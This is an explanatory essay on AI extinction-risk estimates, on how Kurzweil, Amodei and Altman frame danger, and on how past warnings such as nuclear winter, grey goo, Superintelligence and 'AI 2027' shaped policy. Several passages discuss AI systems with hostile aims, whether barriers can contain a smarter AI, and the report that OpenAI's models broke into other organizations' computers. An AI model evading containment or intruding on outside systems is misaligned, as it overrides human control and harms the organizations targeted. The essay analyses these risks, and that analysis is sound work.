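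The best-known question about the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version with an audience at Harvard University, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used the original with 241 AI models from 33 developers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals who answered a similar question.

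| Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 241 language models, published November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| Harvard audience before an event on AI risk, published March 2026 | Adapted from the same question | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| Forecasters of AI progress in 2025 | "Extremely bad" outcomes from human-level AI, such as extinction | Three-quarters gave more than 10% |
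| 1,321 of the AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

In the 2023 survey, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as serious as extinction. The language models add little evidence because they were trained on text discussing these same estimates.

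The format in which people give a forecast can change it enormously. In a survey published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they replied with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they replied with odds of one in some number.

Individual experts' estimates differ at least as widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It puts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts it at 50%.

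Some of the spread in risk estimates comes from people answering different questions. Three estimates by AI company researchers in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) differ in time frame and conditions. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

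Disagreement this wide means that many of these people are badly wrong, but a survey cannot show which ones. Testing a forecaster's calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecasts. Survival would also be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median forecast implied a 97% chance that AI would not cause extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters' implied 99.6%. Avoiding extinction from AI by 2100 is therefore only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts'.

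Epoch AI found that the worried forecasters' median predictions for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate. That is a good reason to listen to them about what next year's models will be able to do, but it is weak evidence about whether those models will kill anyone.

The journalist Amanda Shendruk would discard numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI altogether. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls each one "a hunch with a percent sign", because AI-caused extinction has no long record to base a forecast on, as weather and air crashes do. She is right that the estimates are not measurements. But the lack of a record undermines very low estimates as much as high ones, and anyone who decides how fast to build AI is relying on some estimate, stated or not.

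The charge that optimists set the probability too low is therefore unproven. The weaker charge that some of them haven't justified their estimates is easier to defend. The median researcher in a large survey put the risk at 5%, so an optimist who treats it as negligible should explain why, and Kurzweil's appeal to past success is a weak argument.

### Uneven reasoning: dates for machines, hopes for defences

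Kurzweil supports his forecast of computing power with equations and decades of data, but his forecast that defences will keep up relies mainly on the history of computer viruses. He wanted governments to pay for defences, so he did not assume they would appear by themselves. But the one firm date he gave, for antiviral nanobots, was among his worst predictions.

Kurzweil thought no barrier could contain a more intelligent system, so he wrote that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable" against hostile AI (2005, p. 424). Hibbard replied that a technical strategy could work if people designed the system to have no motive to get around the barriers. He proposed developing AIs that comply with regulation and using them to find and stop those that don't, much as Kurzweil wanted defensive research against pathogens.

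Hibbard's reply is better at exposing an inconsistency in Kurzweil's position than at solving the problem. Twenty-one years later, nobody can reliably check an advanced AI system's goals, and the compliant AIs would need the same check as the others.

Hibbard found another inconsistency in Kurzweil's position. On October 17, 2005, Kurzweil and Bill Joy argued in The New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. For AI, however, Kurzweil preferred an open market and opposed "secretive government programs". Kurzweil could fairly answer that withholding one genome is a narrow restriction while AI is a whole field of technology, but he named no equally narrow restriction for AI.

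Joshua Huminski, a national security analyst, made the charge of uneven reasoning most directly in a July 2024 review for Diplomatic Courier. He complained that Kurzweil leaves the downsides of AI to the end of the new book and then dismisses them. In Huminski's account, Kurzweil expects the market to punish companies that misuse AI, and expects AI to create the cure if a state engineers a virus. Huminski's main objection is that Kurzweil's own forecast undermines this confidence. He argues that if change comes as fast as Kurzweil expects, people will have to adapt within a few years to changes that used to take a generation, and politics is badly equipped for that.

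Kurzweil can reply that defences will accelerate too, which is true for some tasks. But his law of accelerating returns does not apply to markets or legislatures, and faster design would have saved little time on the Covid-19 vaccines because trials and manufacturing were the slow part.

The evidence supports this charge better than the other two, but it does not show that the defences will fail. Kurzweil could largely answer the charge by forecasting defences as he forecasts machines. For example, he could give a date by which health agencies will detect any new pathogen within a week, and a probability that they will meet that date.

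### Wishful thinking and money

In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own chances with their classmates'. On average, they thought themselves more likely than the others to have good experiences and less likely to have bad ones. This optimistic bias concerns how people compare themselves with others, so it may not carry over to disasters that would strike everyone.

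Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) and found no sign that forecasters place a technology they long for just within their own lifetimes. Kurzweil's medical forecasts look more like wishful thinking. He was born in 1948, and he has repeatedly pushed back the date when he expects medicine to add more than a year of life expectancy annually, most recently to about 2032, when he would be 84. His date for human-level AI has not moved and looks much better, so if wishful thinking explains the medical forecasts, it has not affected all his forecasts equally.

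There is less evidence on the influence of money, and it is mixed. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all run companies that build advanced AI. Shendruk's list of published estimates of the chance of catastrophe gives "above zero" for Altman, 10–25% for Amodei and 10–30% for Musk. Amodei's and Musk's estimates suggest that a financial stake doesn't reliably make people play down the danger.

Money may do more to prevent action on AI's risks than to change beliefs about them. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", and he called this a trap because it made even the simplest restraints hard to pass.

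### The case against the pessimists

Pessimists can have interests of their own. Shendruk, like Gebru and Torres, suspects that AI companies benefit when their insiders talk of extinction. China called the American companies' September 2026 appeal for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Warnings also don't always hurt a company's value. When Amodei announced limits on Anthropic's use of its own models in November, the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, though one morning's trading is poor evidence of a motive.

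Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms* that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked in July for an international way to slow the most advanced AI if the risks outpace human oversight. A slowdown could cost them money, but it could also protect the leading companies from competitors that are catching up, so we again can't judge from their interests whether their concern is justified.

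Selection bias is a more serious problem for the pessimists' estimates. People who fear AI are more likely to attend an event about its dangers or make a career of preventing them, which helps explain why the Harvard audience's median was about ten times the researchers'. The opposite bias occurs among people who join a company because they expect AI to cure disease.

Amodei takes the danger seriously but thinks some pessimists treat an argument about incentives as proof. The argument is that a system trained to pursue many goals will learn to seek power. In practice, he writes, models are stranger and less single-minded than these pessimists assume. Some pessimists also extrapolate advances in the means of attack while assuming that defences won't improve.

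Pessimists, in turn, often leave out the harms of delay, though Bostrom and Amodei are exceptions. The survey questions in the table don't cover how many lives AI might save, so the answers reflect only the risks.

Counting the lives AI could save does not always favour speed. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent a third of those deaths, or roughly 20 million, and delaying it by a year would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save 80 million lives on average, but 20 million people would die whom AI would have saved. If the delay lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, it would save 8 million lives and do more harm than good. A pessimist who wants a delay therefore needs some idea of how much it would lower the risk, because a high estimate of the risk is not enough to justify one.

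### How Amodei and Altman have shifted

Before his January essay, Amodei had already put the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records. He has since changed how much he writes about danger and what he wants done about it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one country around 2027. He says a national security adviser would worry that they might have hostile aims of their own, help terrorists, help someone seize power, wreck the economy by outcompeting everyone, or destabilize the world by changing it too fast. He writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. But he calls stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally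 untenable", because other companies and then authoritarian states would carry on.

By the autumn, Amodei wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits, but proposes a legal limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each record-setting model before using it to improve later ones. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

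Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the voluntary 14-day wait to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six voluntary waits would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. The voluntary wait is small even on Amodei's own view of the danger, though the law would cause a substantial delay.

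Amodei takes the danger seriously and gives it a higher probability than the median researcher does. He also describes at length why institutions may not keep up. His weak point is that the good odds he gives for overcoming the obstacles don't fit his own description of them.

Altman's views have changed more. He once wrote that a machine might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). In July 2026 he said the singularity had arrived and would be hugely positive. On a podcast released on December 6, he said instead that people were "on the eve" of it, and that he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for them. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying that it will need limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". Altman described himself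 as a "natural-born tech accelerationist", and according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said he had regretfully come to support a cap.

Setting out OpenAI's position a week earlier, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety improves, and proof of adequate safeguards before AI passes each new threshold. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

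Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That reading is about right if each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if an outside body does both. Altman now gives danger a good deal of attention and admits that he lacks confidence in a good outcome, so the remaining complaint is that his forecasts are uneven. On the same podcast he said the trend towards inventions that used to be impossible "seems certain at this point", and gave space elevators and nanobots as possible examples. He gave no comparable forecast of when the limits would be ready, although OpenAI already had a target date for its automated AI researcher.

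## What warnings and scenarios have changed in practice

People who publish detailed disaster scenarios usually hope that others will act to prevent them. To know whether a scenario worked, a historian has to find out who noticed it, what they did next, and whether they would have done it anyway. The last is the hardest to establish, because warnings tend to spread when many people are already worried.

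### Nuclear winter and "The Day After"

In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues announced at a conference in Washington that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, and the cold would ruin harvests far from the fighting. They estimated that 100 megatons of explosions, or about 1,000 weapons of 100 kilotons each, could be enough to cause one. On November 20 the ABC television network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. About 100 million people watched it, according to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012).

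Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons expected the film *The Day After* to win people over, and supporters of Reagan's defence policy feared that it would. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes nationwide telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Views on weapons and nuclear war did not change, but support for Reagan unexpectedly rose.

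One reason is that the film had few people left to persuade. Overpeck notes that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze by 1982. In a master's thesis that averages national polls, Powell finds that the share of Americans who expected a nuclear war peaked at 40% in 1982, the year before the film, and was 39% in 1983. The polls used different wording, so the averages are rough, but they show no jump after November.

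Warnings may have effects that don't show up in people's opinions on policy. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same households two weeks before the film about nuclear war and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more on people's minds and more of them intended to act against it, but they had less faith that their actions would help. Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film, which suggests that the public argument about it mattered too. But new American missiles were arriving in West Germany that month, and the survey could not separate their effect from the film's.

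The Carnegie Corporation of New York credits the film with the "Reagan reversal", a turn towards arms control, and quotes Reagan's 1984 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But von Hippel (2026) points out in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* that Reagan had used the same words in a radio address in April 1982, a year and a half before he saw the film. In his diary entry for October 10, 1983, Reagan wrote that the film left him "greatly depressed" and that his reaction was "to do all we can to have a deterrent". He also had a real scare to think about, because in early November the Soviet military had come close to mistaking a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for the start of an attack. His national security adviser later recalled that this was on the president's mind, according to the National Security Archive.

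The theory of nuclear winter affected what officials studied more than what they decided. Pentagon experts admitted that they had never considered smoke from burning cities, and Congress ordered research. In 1985, J. J. Gertler, a RAND Corporation analyst, proposed changes such as avoiding cities as targets and using smaller weapons. Two months later, the Defense Department told Congress that the theory only strengthened the case for existing policy. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, found no evident effect on American plans for using nuclear weapons, then or since.

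The historian Lawrence Badash (2009), summarizing the book *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, writes that the Reagan administration eventually accepted nuclear winter as real but claimed that its arms build-up would prevent the war that would cause it. Others also fitted the theory to their existing views. Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, found that hawks used it to argue for missile defence and more modern weapons, while doves used it to argue for disarmament.

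The best evidence that the theory of nuclear winter changed policy comes from the Soviet side. Mikhail Gorbachev told Salon (2000) that knowledge of it was "a great stimulus to us". The combined American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals fell from about 60,000 warheads in 1986 to about 8,000 by 2018. But Gorbachev was speaking some fifteen years after the events, and in an interview with Der Spiegel (2015) he cited the economic burden of the arms race and the Chernobyl accident. Von Hippel gives much of the credit to Gorbachev and to mass protests in Europe and America, which began before anyone had heard of nuclear winter. The theory probably strengthened Gorbachev's resolve, but the cuts had other causes that might have been enough without it.

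### Self-replicating nanomachines

Bill Joy's 2000 essay helped make runaway self-copying nanomachines, or "grey goo", a public issue. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) spread the fear, and in 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles shared it. That June the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology.

Their 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, found no evidence that anyone could build such machines in the foreseeable future. It gave much more attention to nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already putting into products such as sunscreen. A substance can be more toxic as very fine particles than in larger pieces, so the two academies wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and industry to avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

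An unlikely danger had drawn attention to a likelier one, the opposite of what Nordmann feared. Some of this would have happened anyway, since toxicologists were already studying fine particles in polluted air and a campaign group had called for a moratorium on health grounds. The follow-up was also weak, and in 2007 the government's science advisers complained that the government had funded too little of the safety research.

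The US government announced a national nanotechnology programme in January 2000, three months before Joy's essay. Congress responded to the later debate by increasing the field's funding, authorizing about $3.7 billion over four years in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003. The act also ordered a study of responsible development, including self-replicating machines, their release into nature and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The resulting review, published by the National Research Council in 2006, concluded that nobody could yet predict how capable manufacturing by molecular machines might become. Joy had asked scientists to give up such research, but no government abandoned it.

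### "Superintelligence" and the race to build it

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, when very few people worked on AI safety. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter within weeks. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk. The institute used the money to fund 37 research projects. The book also gave academics a respectable work to cite on a subject that many colleagues had regarded as science fiction.

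The book was one of several influences. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute had worked on the problem for over a decade, and Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had published a similar warning that May. Without the book, the field would probably still have grown once AI began to improve quickly, but less work would have been done by then.

Sam Altman also recommended the book, in an early 2015 blog post where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In May he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. Some of its staff later left, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to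 start openai".

A warning can speed up a race to build a technology, because the features that make the technology frightening also make it valuable. Someone who hears that superintelligence would give its owner decisive power, and doubts that rivals will hold back, has a reason to hurry. Something similar happened in 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States began its own research and eventually built one, while Germany never came close. It is uncertain how much the letter contributed, since a British report in 1941 probably did more to turn a small research effort into the Manhattan Project.

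The AI race might have happened even without the warnings. DeepMind was founded in 2010, and Google bought it six months before Bostrom's book appeared. Without OpenAI, other companies would probably have built large language models, perhaps a few years later. The warnings plausibly changed who was in the race and when it intensified, and made some leading companies more interested in safety than they might otherwise have been.

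### "AI 2027" in government

In May 2025, weeks after "AI 2027" came out, the American vice president, JD Vance, told The New York Times that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. In the scenario, humanity goes extinct if the race with China continues, but a reader can accept its account of the rivalry and still conclude that the United States must win.

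President Trump has made the same objection to slowing down, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

The forecasters behind the scenario also run it as an exercise, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. This could affect people more than reading the scenario does, because players have to make decisions under pressure. Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* describes a similar Cold War simulation, in which Gorbachev had minutes to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. The simulation is part of Zubok's account of Gorbachev's moral revulsion at nuclear weapons, and that revulsion may have mattered more to Soviet policy than any published forecast.

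No law or government decision can yet be traced to "AI 2027". Heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the scenario may have made it easier for them to do so publicly. But by then OpenAI's models had broken into other organizations' computers, which would have alarmed even people who had never heard of the scenario.

### Why a successful warning looks like a false alarm

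The year 2000 computer bug, or millennium bug, is the standard example of a warning that people acted on and later dismissed. The programmer Peter de Jager publicized the danger in a 1993 article called "Doomsday 2000", and governments and companies went on to spend an estimated $300 billion or more on checks and repairs. Little went wrong when the date changed, and many people decided that the warning had been a hoax.

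A quiet night was poor evidence that the danger had not been real. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the danger was real, and that repairs would then have a 90% chance of preventing a disaster. The chance of a quiet night was 90% if the danger was real and 100% if it was not. After a quiet night, this person should lower the 50% only to about 47%. If nobody had repaired anything and a real bug was sure to cause a disaster, a quiet night would have lowered it to zero.

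Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia spent far less than the United States on fixing the Y2K bug and also had few failures. This suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary, although countries that started late could use repairs that others had already paid for, and many depended less on old software. Faults that were missed show that the bug was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got the ages of more than 150 pregnant women wrong and so miscalculated their chances of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

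Warnings about AI will be harder to judge this way. In 2000, people could compare millions of computers, some repaired and some not, but no one could compare a world that slowed down an intelligence explosion with one that let it run.

### Whether extinction stories distract people

Critics such as Gebru say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest test of this claim. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various risks.

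The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

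Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so some chance findings were likely. After they corrected for this, only three results in the table were statistically significant: both increases in the first row and the +0.18 in the second. People who read about extinction therefore took it a little more seriously and, if anything, worried more about present harms too. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which would count as distraction from present harms, but it narrowly missed significance and did not recur in Study 3, a larger experiment meant partly to replicate the first two. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

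This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, but five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. People can also report more worry about everything at once on a rating scale, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. The participants were members of the public on a survey website, while the critics are mostly concerned about legislators, regulators and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, treats the effect on those institutions as an open question.

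Critics also say that warnings of extinction bring AI companies investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and rapid progress then made more people worry about extinction. This fits the boom after 2022 but not the founding of OpenAI, where the worry came before the money.

Extinction may be a poor subject for a mass campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for campaigning organizations, which have a practical reason to get the answer right.

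### Public concern in 2026

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, 64% of American adults said the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

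Very little of this can be credited to any particular vision of the future. The question about speed did not ask people for their reasons, and those who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders gave ordinary ones, such as a truck driver in Minnesota who expected self-driving trucks to take his job. Data centres had also become an election issue, and the heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown. To measure the effect of a book or scenario, pollsters would have to survey the same people repeatedly and record what they had read.

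### Features of the more useful visions

The cases differ in how much they gave people to check and to do.

| Vision | Mechanism | Dated steps | Outcomes described | Action proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 bug | Visible in the code | One fixed date | Failure or repair | Repair the software |
| Nuclear winter | Testable with climate models | None | Varied with the size of the war | Cut nuclear arsenals |
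| *The Day After* | Little on how war starts | None | One | None |
| Self-replicating machines | Disputed chemistry | None | One | Give up the research |
| *Superintelligence* | Detailed, but untestable in 2014 | None | Several | Research how to control AI |
| "AI 2027" | Partly measurable | Many | Two endings | Slow down, in one ending |

When warnings explained how the harm would happen, other people could test the danger and sometimes dismiss it. Joy and others had described how nanomachines would do harm, so the Royal Society could judge that route remote and turn to nanoparticles that were already on sale. Dates make a forecast easier to correct, and "AI 2027" gave dates that its forecasters later had to revise. Scenarios with more than one outcome show readers that their choices matter, which people who saw only the ruins of Kansas in *The Day After* may have doubted.

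Whether a warning gave people something they could do seems to have mattered most. Programmers could repair software at once, and donors could pay for AI safety research. But after *The Day After* aired, the presenter Ted Koppel asked the secretary of state, George Shultz, what ordinary citizens could do. Powell recounts that Shultz suggested supporting the president's policies, then avoided the question when Koppel asked what else they could do.

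Six famous cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since warnings and scenarios that changed nothing are mostly forgotten. *Superintelligence* gave no dates and has so far had more visible effects than "AI 2027", which gives many. A warning can also prompt the wrong action. Bostrom's readers could respond by funding safety research or by trying to build superintelligent AI before someone worse did, and Musk did both within a year.
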